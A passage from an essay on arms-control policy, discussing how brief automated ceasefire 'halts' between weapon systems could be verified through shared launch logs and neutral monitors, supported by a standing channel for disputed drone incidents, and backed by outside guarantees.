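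The equivalent for a halt would be a shared log in which each weapon records when it received the order to stop and every shot it fired afterwards. A neutral body would compare these entries with its own sensor data. To hide a launch, a force would have to both falsify its log and evade the neutral body's sensors. The log should identify the side responsible, which the monitors under the Minsk agreements had no authority to do.

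A live feed of every launch would also help the enemy aim. During the halt, the neutral body could give each side only a count of launches, and release their locations later. Commanders would then know whether the halt was largely holding, but not whether a particular battery was about to fire on them.

Charap and colleagues would treat interference with the monitors' sensors as a violation in itself. This is sensible during a truce, when there should be little jamming. But at the start of a halt, both armies may be jamming each other heavily, and some of it will blind the monitors by accident. A rule could give both sides the first half-minute to switch off any jamming that affects the monitors.

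### A channel for disputed incidents

Joint commissions keep accidents from escalating because officers can explain a stray shot before anyone retaliates. Russian and Ukrainian officers served together on such a commission from 2015 to 2017. For a future truce, the Geneva Centre for Security Policy proposes a similar body so that the two militaries can talk directly, perhaps with a third-party liaison team.

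Such a commission would barely have time to start a call during a five-minute halt. Its members would have to agree in advance what each side may say and what happens next. For example, if a drone lost its link and drifted over the line, its owner could send a standard message within 30 seconds, giving the drone's position and permission to shoot it down. The other side would destroy it, and the halt would continue.

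An attacker could send the same message to disguise the start of an attack. The rule could therefore be limited to a few drones at a time, few enough for the defences to handle easily. If one side reported fifty lost drones at once, the other should prepare for an attack, because even a fault that large would justify doing so. Officers on both sides could use the remaining minutes to discuss anything that did not fit a standard message, and should have the authority to extend the halt while they talked.

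Two governments have to set up a communication channel before a crisis, because they could not draft standard messages while their drones were fighting. Charap and colleagues blame the failure of the Minsk agreements partly on haphazard, rushed negotiations, which political leaders conducted instead of technical experts.

### Guarantees and exceptions

An outside power could guarantee a halt by promising to punish whoever broke it. The promise would not stop a missile, which would land while the outsider was still deciding what had happened. It could only deter a government that cared about the consequences in the following weeks. A more practical guarantee might be a promise to give a stock of interceptors to any side attacked during a halt. Pechenkina's results suggest that a promise this costly would be more effective than a diplomatic warning, but there are too few past guarantees to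 say how much more.

These comparisons stretch the evidence. Sixty-five days, the low end of the range for failed civil-war truces, is nearly 19,000 times as long as a five-minute halt. The research also measures whether fighting resumes, but a halt may do its job even if fighting resumes more slowly under human control. Werner and Yuen's warning about unnatural truces still applies to some extent, because a program starts the halt whether or not either side is satisfied with its position. A side that was winning will probably want to continue, and the halt gives its government a chance to decide against this but no new reason to do so.

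Researchers disagree about whether a truce should be easy to change. Charap and colleagues criticise the Minsk agreements for having no way to adapt when the two sides missed deadlines, and recommend setting conditions, such as repeated violations, that would trigger renegotiation. *Does flexibility promote the implementation of civil war ceasefire agreements*, however, reports that civil war agreements with more flexible provisions were more likely to be violated. Flexible terms rely on the two sides continuing to deal with each other, and can make each side's promises harder to believe.

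The two findings come from different kinds of war, but a halt could draw on both. Its rules could stay fixed until it ended, so that neither side could claim an exception in the middle of an attack. Officers from both sides could meet after every halt to compare the logs and change the threshold or the width of the zone before the next one.
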